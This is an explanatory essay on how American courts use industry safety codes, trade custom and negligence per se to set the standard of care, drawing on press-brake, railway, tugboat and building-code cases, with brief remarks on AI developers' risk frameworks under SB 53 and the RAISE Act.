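# Industry Safety Codes as Evidence of the Standard of Care in United States Courts

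## What a safety code is and how it can reach a jury

A safety code is a written set of rules for making, installing or using something safely, such as how to wire a house or where a metal press needs a guard. Governments write some codes. Private bodies write many others, called consensus codes, through committees of manufacturers, users and other interested parties. A consensus code has no legal force until a government adopts it, but American courts have come to let juries consult such codes when deciding whether a defendant was careful enough. This practice now matters to the AI industry because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

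### An injury at a press brake

*Sawyer v. Dreis & Krump Mfg. Co* (Simons, 1986), a decision of New York's highest court, concerned an accident at a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. The operator holds the sheet with both hands against stops at the back of the machine and steps on a pedal, and a ram comes down 14 inches to bend it. Philip Sawyer had worked on press brakes for five years when the ram crushed his hand. Nobody else saw the accident, and he could not remember it. He sued the manufacturer, Dreis & Krump, and called an engineer who blamed the lack of guards and adequate warnings. Dreis & Krump brought Sawyer's employer, Cambridge Filter, into the suit so that it would share any award. A booklet of safety requirements for press brakes, published under the name of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), dealt with guarding, but no law obliged the manufacturer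 to follow it.

Sawyer's lawyers argued negligence alongside product liability, a separate body of law that depends more on the product's condition than on its maker's conduct. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove four elements. First, the defendant owed him a duty of care, as a company that sells a machine owes one to the people who will foreseeably work at it. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than the law requires. Third, the breach caused an injury. Fourth, the injury amounts to damage that the law compensates, as a crushed hand does.

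Sawyer's main difficulty was proving causation. His engineer thought that the sheet had slipped and that Sawyer had stepped on the pedal while reaching for it by reflex. The manufacturer said that Sawyer had set the stops carelessly, so the sheet slid off the back and dragged his hands under the ram. A safety code may help a jury decide whether a press brake ought to have a guard, but it cannot establish which account of the accident is correct.

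The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of a defendant, usually that of a reasonable person in the circumstances. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) traces it to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a haystack that caught fire by itself and damaged nearby buildings. Neighbours had repeatedly warned the owner, but he sincerely believed there was no danger. He lost because the test was what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, whatever he himself believed. The same test applies to a manufacturer of presses, and a safety code is useful there because few jurors know what a prudent press manufacturer does.

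The judge decides whether a duty exists, which evidence the jury may hear and what instructions on the law it receives. The jury decides what happened and, in most cases, whether the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care. A judge may decide breach without a jury only when the evidence reasonably supports a single answer. In a later appeal over another press, which FindLaw reproduces, New York judges refused to end the case before trial. They held that the manufacturer's failure to follow ANSI standards might be evidence of negligence if those standards reflected the industry's general custom, so a trial had to settle the matter.

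A civil plaintiff must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove each element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Who writes codes, who approves them and who can enforce them

ANSI's name on the press-brake booklet misleads people. According to ANSI's *Standards FAQs*, ANSI does not develop standards but accredits the procedures of the more than 240 independent organisations that do, and approves the results as American National Standards. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), by contrast, writes codes, including the National Electrical Code.

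ANSI (2025) sets the procedure that accredited developers must follow. Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and the developer may not require voters to belong to any organisation. The voting committee, which ANSI calls the consensus body, should balance the interests at stake, and the developer must consider at least the producer, user and general-interest categories. For safety standards, balance customarily means that no category holds more than a third of the seats. The developer announces the project, publishes the draft for public comment and tries to resolve every objection that comes with reasons. It must tell each objector in writing what it did about the objection and why. Unresolved objections go back to the committee, whose members may then change their votes.

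In ANSI's example of consensus, a majority of the committee casts a ballot, abstentions included, and at least two-thirds of those voting yes or no approve. Developers may propose another method. On a committee of 30, manufacturers may hold ten seats. If everyone votes and all ten manufacturers object, the other twenty can still approve the standard with exactly two-thirds of the vote. If one of the twenty abstains, the nineteen approvals out of 29 votes fall short, and the manufacturers have blocked the standard. So under these rules a single industry cannot write a safety standard alone, but it can often stop one it dislikes.

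Philo (1965), in *Use of Safety Standards, Codes and Practices in Tort Litigation*, called codes a "low-level consensus" that usually demands much less than due care. Philo was a plaintiffs' lawyer writing for other plaintiffs' lawyers, and he mostly asserted his explanation of why industries adopt the codes they do, with less evidence to support it. He was also describing ANSI's predecessor, under earlier rules. Still, a code that needs the approval of two-thirds of a mixed committee will tend to contain what most members can accept, which may fall short of the best available practice.

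ANSI approval is largely a check on procedure. ANSI's *American National Standards* page describes oversight committees that assess evidence of compliance with the rules, but the board that approves standards must also refuse any that is unfair, contrary to the public interest or unsuitable for national use. Under the ordinary maintenance schedule, the developer must revise or reaffirm a standard within five years unless it gets an extension, and approval expires after ten years without action. A lawyer therefore has to ask which edition was current when the defendant built the machine and which was current when the accident happened.

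The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), by contrast, is an agency of the federal Department of Labor, and its rules bind employers. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) hears employers' challenges without a jury. In the case of a worker injured on an unguarded plate roll, OSHRC explained that to enforce a rule, the Secretary of Labor has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, among other things, that the rule applied and that the employer failed to comply.

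A private standard can nonetheless become an OSHA rule. In OSHRC's *Diebold 6767*, the employer traced OSHA's rule on mechanical power presses to a 1971 ANSI standard. That standard left out press brakes, which ANSI covered in a separate standard in 1973. Press brakes stayed under OSHA's general rule on machine guarding, but OSHA (1981) said in reply to an enquiry that an employer had to provide safeguards at least to the extent that the 1973 standard recommended. The 1973 standard therefore came close to being law for employers, while it remained a recommendation for the manufacturer.

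Another reason for lawyers to look beyond OSHA is the age of its regulations. Claims Journal (2017), a trade publication for insurers, reported that OSHA's machine-guarding regulations had not changed since 1975, while most standards in ANSI's B11 series each covered one category of machine.

### The ways a code can enter a trial

Dreis & Krump's lawyer put the booklet before Sawyer's jury as proof of custom, meaning what firms in a trade ordinarily do. He argued that providing guards and safety tools was customarily the employer's job. Injured workers use codes against manufacturers more often than this example might suggest, but the rules don't reserve codes for plaintiffs. A committee can recommend a practice that hardly anyone follows, so a party who uses a code to prove custom must also show that the trade actually follows it.

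A code can also come in as law. A legislature or agency may adopt it by name without reprinting the text (incorporation by reference). In many states, an unexcused breach of such a law is then negligence per se, a breach of the standard of care in itself. Sometimes a legislature writes the requirement directly into the statute. *Bingham v. CTS Corp* (Gilbert, 1991) concerned another press brake, which had crushed a worker's wrist, and a section of the California Labor Code that used the phrase "point of operation guard". The court held that the phrase covers any device that keeps a worker's hands out of the danger area while the press runs. With a private code, the court has no statutory phrase to interpret, and the parties argue about what reasonable firms do.

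A safety code very often reaches the jury through an expert witness. In a published New York case, a worker had lost a finger where a metal-forming machine draws material between its rollers. His engineer, Eric Heiberg, said that the machine lacked an adequate guard there and did not comply with a 1983 ANSI standard. The standard gave Heiberg's opinion some support from outside the case. Lawyers can also use standards to challenge the other side's expert. Philo advised asking the defendant's expert which standards existed in the industry, since an expert who does not know them loses much of his authority with a jury.

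Heiberg also said that safer designs were available when the manufacturer built the machine. If a company claims that no workable guard existed, a code that describes one is good evidence that a safer design was feasible. Codes can also show what a defendant knew or should have known. Philo's example was an English ban, nearly twenty years old when he wrote, on a two-handed control for power presses that workers generally bypassed. A manufacturer with access to that ban could hardly call the bypassing unforeseeable. In Sawyer's case, Dreis & Krump had delivered the ANSI booklet to Cambridge Filter before the accident, which would help prove that the employer knew about guarding, whether or not other firms followed the booklet.

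A standard's date matters differently for these two purposes. Hurwitz and Lu report that a federal appeals court let experts use an ANSI standard issued after a machine was sold to show that a safer design was feasible, while Mississippi's highest court held that a 1975 engineering standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. They drafted their survey of 107 cases with ChatGPT and then edited it, so its accounts of individual decisions need checking. The distinction is sound, though, because a safer design is often feasible before the industry generally knows that it should be used.

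A safety code offered as evidence can be hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that its content is true. If a lawyer reads out a committee's sentence that unguarded presses crush hands, in order to prove that they do, the sentence is hearsay. It is not hearsay if he reads it only to prove that the manufacturer had received a warning, because the warning counts as notice even if it was mistaken. Philo explains that the rule against hearsay exists because nobody can question the absent speaker about sincerity, memory and perception. The same problem arises with a committee that voted years ago in another city, so a code offered for its truth needs an exception to the rule.

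### Admissibility, weight and conclusive effect

When a lawyer offers a code as evidence, the judge has to rule on its admissibility, meaning whether the jury may hear it. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Hurwitz and Lu point out that formal standards carry this danger because jurors may take them for legal requirements. Trial judges have considerable discretion over these decisions. In a 2023 ruling on experts who relied on regulations, codes and standards, the New York courts repeated that admitting expert evidence is generally up to the trial judge.

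Weight is how much a piece of admitted evidence counts, and the jury decides it. A juror may think an ANSI standard is the best available guide to what a careful manufacturer does, or may think it was out of date and that industry had too much influence over it. Evidence of negligence is proof that the jury may weigh with everything else and is free to reject. Evidence has conclusive effect when the jury is not legally free to reject it. If a code were conclusive against a defendant, a jury that found a departure from it would have to find a breach of the standard of care, regardless of the other evidence. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and damage.

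The judge in Sawyer's trial admitted the ANSI booklet but gave the jury no instruction on how much weight it should carry. The employer's lawyer asked the judge to explain that the booklet's requirements were only some evidence of negligence, and asked again when the jury requested the booklet for the jury room. The judge refused both times. The jurors cleared Sawyer of fault and divided responsibility for a substantial award equally between the manufacturer and the employer, but there is no way to know whether they treated the booklet as binding. Simons held that the judge was right to admit it. The jury could count the requirements as some evidence of negligence if it first found that they represented general custom in the industry, but even then they were not conclusive, and the judge should have told the jury so. The court ordered a new trial because of that error and several others,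 including letting the engineer speculate about how the accident happened.

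## Industry practice as evidence, 1880s to The T.J. Hooper (1932)

When Simons ruled on Sawyer's press brake, he could take for granted that a jury may hear evidence of a trade's usual practice and still find that practice inadequate. A century earlier, American courts disagreed on both points. Some let an employer escape liability by proving that it did what other firms did, while others did not let the jury hear that evidence.

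### Two answers to the same defence

A narrow-gauge railway in Pennsylvania carried standard-width cars by lifting their bodies onto narrow trucks (wheeled frames). Where the bearings did not fit, workers secured hardwood blocks under them with telegraph wire. A brakeman died in an accident on one of these cars. The plaintiff's own witnesses testified that narrow-gauge railways regularly carried cars in this way. None called the practice dangerous, though one said he "had his doubts".

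The state's highest court threw out the judgment against the railway in 1890. Mitchell wrote in *Titus v. Bradford etc. R* that "the unbending test of negligence" in methods and machinery was the ordinary usage of the business. Proof of danger would not have helped the plaintiff, because some work is hazardous and an employer does not guarantee his workers' safety. Juries have to judge individual conduct, Mitchell said, but they must not set a standard that in effect dictates how a whole business community operates. He relied on an earlier case about a saw that lacked a spreader, a safety attachment. Some people thought the spreader valuable, but few mills used one, so the owner was not negligent.

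Pennsylvania's courts kept to this view. The state's Supreme Court repeated Mitchell's warning about juries in 1891, and the Superior Court treated his rule as binding in 1897. The rule also appeared outside Pennsylvania. In *Chicago & Great Western Ry. Co. v. Armstrong* (1896), the Illinois Appellate Court defined a reasonably safe method as one that is safe by the usages of the business, but added that the usages should be those of prudent and careful men.

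Maine's highest court had already ruled the other way. A miner named Mayhew was breaking rock under a contract that paid him by the foot, and he reached his work across a platform 270 feet down the shaft. In December 1881 the company cut a hole in the platform for a ladder, about three feet by two. It provided no rail or light and did not warn Mayhew, who fell 35 feet through the hole. The company wanted to ask the man who had cut it, a miner for twenty-five years, whether he had ever seen a railing around a ladder hole. The trial judge did not allow the question.

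In *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co* (1884), Barrows upheld the refusal to admit evidence of other mines' practice. He wrote that even if every mine since the biblical metalworker Tubal-Cain had left such holes unguarded, that would not tend to show the practice was prudent. He defined ordinary care as the care that prudent people take, and said that "custom" and "average" had no proper place in the definition. He also reasoned that the jurors could judge an unmarked hole as well as any miner could, and that testimony about other mines would have drawn them into side disputes over whether those holes resembled this one.

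The facts explain some of the difference. The brakeman had worked with the mixed cars for five or six months and had helped to lift bodies onto trucks, whereas Mayhew did not know the hole was there. Even so, the two statements of law are incompatible. Mitchell's rule makes a trade's usual practice the standard of care, even if that practice is careless, while Barrows's rule keeps evidence of the practice from the jury, even if it shows that the trade is careful.

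The United States Supreme Court took a middle position in the case of another brakeman. In February 1899 a Texas railway sent Behymer onto the roofs of some freight cars to let off the brakes, though everyone concerned knew the roofs were icy. The engine moved the cars and stopped suddenly, a projecting nail caught his trousers, and he fell between the cars. The railway wanted the jury told that its liability depended on whether it had handled the train in the usual way. In *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, Holmes (1903) held that the trial judge had been right to ask the jury about ordinary care instead. "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," he wrote, but the test is "a standard of reasonable prudence," whether or not people usually meet it. Freight trains ordinarily bump and jerk, but a jury could still find that a crew with a man on an icy roof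 had to stop gently. Holmes called this a commonplace of the law, which overstated the agreement among state courts.

### The tugs without working radios

Lawyers now cite *The T.J. Hooper* for Holmes's position. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia for New York and New England, each towing three barges loaded with coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge on that stretch of coast, around midnight on March 8 in fair weather. A gale caught them near Atlantic City the next day. The last barge in each tow sprang a leak and sank on March 10, after the tugs had taken off the crews.

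One barge was overloaded. The other took in at least a foot of water a day, and an expert for the barge owner conceded that more than five inches made a barge unfit for sea. The parties also disputed whether the tugs should have sheltered at the breakwater. Four other tugs with similar tows had done so, and the masters of three of them testified that they had heard weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day. Neither the *Hooper* nor the *Montrose* heard them, because the only radios aboard were the masters' own and neither worked properly. The *Montrose*'s master, who had a homemade set, said that he would certainly have put in if he had heard the reports.

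No statute required the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* to carry a radio, so Coxe (1931), who tried the case without a jury, looked to the practice of the trade. One master testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs carried sets. Coxe found that using a radio was an almost universal practice and held that the owner had a duty to supply one that worked.

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) reached the same result from nearly the opposite finding. He said there was no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, since only one line did so and the others relied on their crews. Coxe had counted tugs that had a radio aboard, whoever owned it, while Hand counted owners who supplied one. Both counts could be accurate, so a finding of custom depends heavily on how the judge describes the practice.

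Hand then asked whether the industry's failure to generally adopt radios was a complete defense. He admitted that some courts, including his own, had written as if general practice set the standard. Common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, he said, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what is required. An adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it, and gave them warnings of dangers they could get in no other way. Those warnings were especially important for a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges.

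Hand did not strictly need to condemn a whole trade, because he also found that this one had no custom. Some tugs had receivers and some did not, and he reasoned that where some have thought a device necessary, a court can say that they were right. Mitchell had ruled out that inference in the saw case. Hand was also applying maritime law, and he held the tugs liable because they were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, without working radios. Later courts nevertheless took his remarks about a lagging trade as a general statement of negligence law.

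Richard Epstein, a law professor, is a prominent defender of custom. *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (Epstein, 1992) reviews the theory and history that preceded Hand's decision, and in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* he wrote that he still defends custom in a wide range of tort and contractual contexts. The facts of the tugs' case offer some support for custom. Coxe found that the trade had not lagged in adopting radios, so he could hold the tugs' owner liable by the trade's own practice. The barge owner also had a towing contract with the tugs' owner and could have asked for a working radio. If people have bargained over a risk, a court that later demands more protection may make them pay for something they chose not to buy.

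That argument is weaker for the owners of the coal, because their contracts were with the barges and they had less opportunity to bargain over what a tug carried. Hand also did not overturn a settled rule. *Mayhew* is older than *Titus*, and both Holmes and Hand cited a Supreme Court railway case from the early 1880s. I think the fairer criticism is that Hand announced a broad principle when a narrower one would have decided the case.

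### Putting numbers on a precaution

Hand had weighed the cost of a radio against the danger it would avert. He turned that comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), another barge case. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the size of the resulting loss. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Zipursky, in *Sleight of hand*, calls the formula perhaps the most central idea of many first-year torts classes.

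Suppose, with invented figures, that a working radio costs $100 a year. Without it, a tug has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing a barge and cargo worth $50,000 in a storm that the forecast would have let it avoid. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year, so the owner should buy the radio. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $50 a year, and the owner could reasonably do without the radio. The calculation should count only the losses that the precaution would prevent. If the radio prevented half of the losses in the first example, it would save $250 a year, still more than it costs.

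Tug owners' usual practice is informative because they know what radios cost and how often they break. An owner who bears the storm losses himself also has good reason to weigh the cost of a radio accurately against the losses it would prevent. But suppose a radio costs $100 a year and prevents $500 in losses, of which the owner bears only a tenth and the cargo owners bear the rest. The radio saves him only $50, so he goes without, and so do his competitors. The trade then has a custom of not carrying radios, even though they would prevent more in losses than they cost.

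A custom can also persist after the prices that justified it have changed. If radios used to cost $800 a year, owners were right not to buy them, but they may have continued to go without them after the price fell to $100. A court that treated the custom as conclusive would be judging the owners' decision by the old price.

Real cases seldom supply such figures. Hand wrote in 1940 that the three factors could not be quantified even in principle, because they require value judgements. In 1949 he repeated that nobody could quantify them in practice. The formula is still useful for working out why a trade follows a practice, and whether its reasons take account of the people it may injure.

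### The modern rule

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but do not have to. Under Section 13, as quoted in Open Casebook, complying with custom is evidence that conduct "is not negligent but does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence but does not prove it. The increased risk matters because a firm may also depart from custom by being more careful than its rivals.

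New York's highest court explained the value of evidence of custom in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant's suit over a glass bathtub door. A custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others a chance to learn the safe way. It need not be universal. In the passage reproduced in Lumen Learning's *Use of Custom*, the court said that proof that someone followed a custom may establish due care, and that ignoring a custom may establish liability if the departure caused the accident.

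This rule also helps defendants. In 2017 Iowa's highest court considered the case of a high school baseball player hit by a foul ball in an unprotected part of the dugout. Justice Wiggins found enough evidence to support the jury's verdict against the school, but held that the trial judge should have admitted the school's evidence of custom. Mayhew's employer had made the same argument and lost. Judges may also find that a whole trade has lagged, but a federal appeals court warned in a 1996 boat-building case that they need good reason to do so. Legislatures sometimes give defendants who followed written codes more protection than the common law does.

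### Why doctors had a different rule

In medical malpractice, courts traditionally let the profession set the standard of care. A doctor who followed customary practice was not negligent, and a patient usually needed another doctor to testify about what that practice was. The usual justification is that jurors cannot tell good treatment from bad without medical training, and that patients often do badly even when nobody has been careless, so a jury that reasoned backwards from the injury might hold a careful doctor liable.

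A court that defers to custom must still decide whose custom counts. Open Casebook raises the question of whether judges should allow for the limited resources of some communities or hold every doctor to a national standard. A rural clinic without a particular scanner may meet a standard that allows for local resources but fail a national one.

In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court gave no deference to professional custom. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, a disease that can destroy sight, and the court held the doctors negligent as a matter of law for following that practice. Researchers have since studied whether such screening is worth its cost. UNLV Law's *Beyond Custom* lists a 1996 cost-effectiveness study and a 1989 article calling on judges to defer to medical practice guidelines.

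The American Law Institute has since moved medicine closer to the general rule. UNLV Law's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* explains that the Institute's 2024 Restatement of Medical Malpractice uses a "reasonable physician" standard, which customary practice informs but does not determine.

Technical difficulty alone cannot justify deference to custom, because engineering is also difficult and juries decide engineering cases with the help of experts. A trade's custom deserves more weight when its members see the results of their work often enough to learn from them, and when they either bear the losses from their mistakes or deal with customers who understand the risk. Medicine meets this last condition poorly because patients often cannot judge what they are getting, just as the tenants in *Trimarco* could not tell ordinary glass from safety glass. The traditional medical rule therefore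 depends heavily on trusting doctors' training and their duty to patients.

A new industry has had less time to learn from accidents. Hurwitz and Lu describe an early stage of technology in which competing designs multiply, firms keep what they know to themselves, and the risks are poorly understood. A common practice at that stage may be little more than what the first few firms happened to do. AI developers may not yet share enough practices to have a custom.

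## Codes enacted into law and negligence per se, from 1889

No statute required tugs to carry radios, so Hand had to weigh the price of a radio against the danger of a storm. When a legislature has prescribed a precaution, many courts skip that comparison and treat an unexcused failure to take it as negligence per se. Courts can treat a violation of a private safety code the same way if a government has adopted the code.

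### An unlabelled poison and an unlit buggy

A Minnesota drugstore clerk sold a woman a deadly poison without the "Poison" label that a statute required. She did not know what it was, took it and died. The store's owner argued that selling unlabelled poison had never been negligent at common law, and that the statute gave nobody a right to sue.

Mitchell of Minnesota's highest court (not the Pennsylvania judge of the same name who decided the railway case) rejected the argument in *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889). He reasoned that negligence is the breach of a legal duty, whether the duty comes from the common law or from a statute that protects others. At common law, somebody has to work out how much care the duty requires, but a statute fixes the amount in advance, so a breach is "conclusive evidence of negligence, or, in other words, negligence per se". The woman's family still had an ordinary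 negligence claim, and the owner was liable for his clerk as any employer would be.

The same court applied this reasoning to machinery in a 1916 decision, which Hall Approved reproduces. A manufacturer had admitted selling a machine in Minnesota without certain guards on its feeder. The court said that if the state's statutes penalised such a sale, the manufacturer was clearly negligent per se.

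In New York's leading case, the defendant used a statute against the victim. On the night of August 21, 1915, William Martin and his wife were driving a buggy without lights near Tarrytown when Samuel Herzog's car came around a curve and hit them. Martin died. His widow said that Herzog had been on the wrong side of the road. Herzog replied that Martin had been negligent too, because a state statute required lights on the buggy. At that time, a victim whose own negligence contributed to an accident normally recovered nothing. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the missing lights but that driving without them was not negligence in itself, and they found for the widow.

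In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), the New York Court of Appeals held that the judge had instructed the jury wrongly. Cardozo wrote that the unexcused omission of the lights was "negligence in itself" and that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a statutory duty. He treated causation as a separate question. Mrs Martin said that moonlight, an electric lamp and the car's own lights had lit the scene, so lamps on the buggy might have made no difference. But the jury did not have to believe her, and it could infer that the darkness had contributed from the fact that the car hit an unseen, unlit buggy more than an hour after sundown. Hogan, dissenting, stressed the evidence that the Martins had kept to the edge of their own side and that Herzog's lights had illuminated the whole road.

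Scholars disagreed about why a criminal statute should decide negligence in a civil case. *A Rationale of Negligence Per Se*, an *Indiana Law Journal* note from about 1951, sets out the two main positions. Thayer had argued in 1914 that an ordinarily prudent person would not break the law. Lowndes replied in 1932 that crime and carelessness have no necessary connection, and that judges who declared a breach negligent were taking over the jury's work. The note answers Lowndes by arguing that judges already withdraw a question from the jury once experience has settled it, and that a legislature represents the community as well as twelve jurors do.

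That answer is persuasive only if the statute still reflects what the community thinks careful people do. The *Rationale* note cites, as an example, a court that found a motorist negligent for driving at seven miles an hour where the limit was six. The note argues that judges should check whether a statute is obsolete before using it to measure care.

### The steps of the test

A person who relies on negligence per se must first identify a law that imposes a specific duty and show that the other side broke it. The poison statute was specific because it told sellers what to put on the bottle. Some regulations only describe a goal. New Jersey Courts' *Evidence of and Per Se Negligence* (2016), a model instruction for juries, cites a 1990 hospital case in which the court found that a regulation stated an objective or aspiration rather than a standard of care.

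Code writers generally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a city adopts a code with the wording "machines should have guards," an owner without a guard has not broken the law. The recommendation may still help show what careful owners do, but it is not conclusive proof that this owner was careless.

The injured person must also belong to the class of people whom the law protects. Lights on a buggy protect other travellers, and Herzog was one. Some old factory acts required guards on machinery only to protect employees, so an injured visitor could not rely on a breach.

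The injury must also be the kind that the lawmakers wanted to prevent. The classic example is the 1874 English case *Gorris v. Scott*. A shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but Parliament had required pens to stop disease spreading among animals, so the sheep's owner could not rely on the breach.

A breach does not count as negligence if the person had a good excuse. The California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669* (1967) excuses someone who did what a person of ordinary prudence, wanting to obey the law, would have done in the circumstances. It also excuses a child who took the care expected of a similar child, unless the child was doing something that normally only qualified adults do. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 420. Negligence per se*, the person who claims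 the excuse has to prove it, and the judge should not ask the jury to consider an attempt to comply unless there is evidence of one. If Martin's lamp had blown out a minute before the collision and he had been pulling over to relight it, he would have had an excuse.

Finally, the breach must have caused the injury. If the woman in Minnesota had already known that the bottle held poison, the druggist's failure to label it would not have caused her death.

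The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025) explains that the jury normally decides whether someone broke the law and whether the breach caused the harm. The judge decides whether the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of injury that occurred. A plaintiff who fails on negligence per se can still try to prove ordinary negligence.

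### Three effects of a breach

Once the test is satisfied, the effect of the breach depends on the state and the kind of law. In *Osborne*, the breach was conclusive proof of negligence. Section 669 creates a rebuttable presumption, so the jury must find negligence unless the defendant proves an excuse. Under the weakest rule, a breach is only evidence of negligence.

The first two effects are more similar than they appear, because Cardozo's rule also covered only unexcused breaches. In both New York and California, a driver without lights would lose the argument that lights were unnecessary on a quiet road. If the breach were only evidence of negligence, he could make that argument to the jury and might win.

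Section 669 applies to any "statute, ordinance, or regulation of a public entity", so it applies to a city's ordinance just as it does to an act of the state legislature. But courts do not always apply the presumption to adopted codes. According to a 2019 decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California, courts had applied negligence per se to building codes only "in limited situations".

New Jersey Courts give trial judges two alternative instructions to choose between in each case. Under the first, the jury decides whether a breach of a statute was negligence. Under the second, the breach is negligence. New Jersey judges have treated breaches of speeding laws only as evidence of negligence, and did the same when a landlord failed to supply the deadbolts that a statute required. They gave conclusive effect to a driving statute that already incorporated the common-law standard of care,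 since proving a breach of such a statute also proves negligence, almost by definition.

### New York's line between statutes and lesser laws

New York courts generally choose between these effects according to who made the law. Kevin Elliott was climbing down from the top row of bleachers at a public school in the Bronx when he fell about four feet off an open end that had no handrail. The trial judge ruled that the city had been negligent per se because its own building code required guardrails.

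In *Elliott v. City of New York* (2001), the New York Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It held that breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty is negligence per se, but breach of a city ordinance is only evidence of negligence. The City Council had passed the guardrail provision at issue in 1968. The state legislature later re-enacted the reorganised city code but did not ratify its individual provisions, so the guardrail provision remained a local law.

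The court took its reasons from *Major v. Waverly & Ogden, Inc.* (1960). Pearl Major got up from watching television in a dark room, went through the wrong opening and fell down a staircase with no light or handrail. A state commission had written the building code that required both, and the village had accepted it. She argued that the breach should be conclusive proof of negligence and that her own carelessness should be no defence. Judge Froessel disagreed, partly because the code's main purpose was to provide uniform standards and reduce construction costs. He also held that only the legislature could change the common law in this way. A commission could amend its rules whenever it liked, whereas a statute stays fixed until the legislature changes it.

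New York's distinction makes little sense as a measure of safety. A handrail prevents the same falls whether a legislature or a village requires it, and a specialist commission may know more about staircases than legislators do. Cardozo had already acknowledged the criticism that an ordinance, too, is law within its own sphere. The better argument for the distinction is about who has authority to make state law. If every breach of a local rule were conclusive proof of negligence, hundreds of councils and boards could each change part of the state's negligence law, probably without meaning to.

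The New York rule has an exception for some local laws that began as state law. In *Yenem Corp. v 281 Broadway Holdings*, Ciparick (2012) considered an 18-foot-deep excavation that had left a neighbouring Manhattan building leaning by about nine inches. A section of the city's code required anyone digging more than ten feet down to protect adjoining buildings. The section came from an 1855 state law, and its wording and purpose had remained substantially the same. The court held the developers liable regardless of how careful they had been, which goes further than negligence per se. New York courts were still applying both the rule and the exception in 2024.

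Other states have different rules. Florida and several southern and western states may treat the breach of a local building code as negligence per se, according to Primerus' *Statutes, Violations and per se Negligence*, an overview by a defence lawyer.

Elliott's case also shows that a party relying on a code must first show that it applies. At his second trial the jury again found for him, this time after hearing that a breach was only some evidence of negligence. The New York Appellate Division then dismissed the claim in *Elliott v City of New York* (2005). The guardrail rule covered only places where at least 200 people gathered, and Elliott's own expert had estimated that the bleachers held fewer than 100. He had no other evidence that they were unsafe.

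### How a private code becomes law

Nebraska's fire code, for example, incorporates industry codes by reference. Nebraska's Revised Statutes (2023) required the state's fire rules to conform generally to the 2012 editions of NFPA 1, a general fire code, and the NFPA's Life Safety Code, except for requirements that would be unduly costly without substantially improving safety. The Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *153 Neb. Admin. Code, ch. 1, § 001* adopts a list of NFPA codes by number and edition, including NFPA 1 and standards for fire extinguishers and sprinklers.

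The Nebraska regulation adopts those codes as they stood when it took effect, so a later edition is not binding there until the state adopts it. ACHR News' *Nebraska Adopts NFPA Safety Codes* (2004) reported that the state had adopted the 2003 edition of NFPA 1 that year. A lawyer with a Nebraska fire case therefore has to find out which edition was law when the alleged breach occurred.

A government can also change the text it adopts. One clause in NFPA 1 covers subjects on which neither the code nor any other applicable law sets a requirement. It makes compliance with other NFPA standards, or with other nationally recognised standards that have official approval, "prima facie evidence" of compliance with the code's intent. Such evidence is enough to establish a point unless the other side rebuts it. But the Nebraska State Fire Marshal's *State of Nebraska Amendments to the 2012 Edition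 of NFPA 1* (2019) prints this clause among its changes to the code, apparently as a deletion. Anyone who read only NFPA's published book could therefore mistake the clause for Nebraska law.

A similar clause is in force in New Jersey. Where the state's fire code and other laws have no specific rule, the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Intent and purpose* makes compliance with NFPA standards, or with others that the fire official approves, prima facie evidence that the fire code's intent has been met. Snohomish County's *Subjects not regulated by the fire code* (2007) does much the same in Washington State. Such a clause helps a building owner who followed an NFPA standard, but only in showing that he met the code's intent. A jury could still find that reasonable care required more. The clause also doesn't make it unlawful to depart from the NFPA standard, since an owner may be able to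 meet the code's intent in another way.

Older buildings are often exempt from newer codes. In *Filing Representative Training for Class 2 Code and Zoning Representatives*, Colgate told people who file plans with New York City that a lawfully built older building keeps its exemption unless a new rule is retroactive or an alteration triggers an upgrade. A repair can also end the exemption. CityLand's *NOV for Low Parapet Upheld* describes a Manhattan owner who relied on the 1938 code to justify low walls around his roof. The buildings department answered that the walls had lost their exemption because he had work done on them in 2007.

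An owner who relies on a building's age may have to prove what the old rules required and that the building met them. Pospis Law's *Court of Appeals Reverses Summary Judgment for Defendants* (2014) recounts the case of Joseph Powers, who climbed through a window onto a flat roof in Manhattan and fell 25 feet down an unguarded air shaft. The court refused the owners' request to dismiss the claim before trial because they had not proved how the roof was finished in 1909, and an occupancy certificate issued 29 years before the accident did not show compliance with every code.

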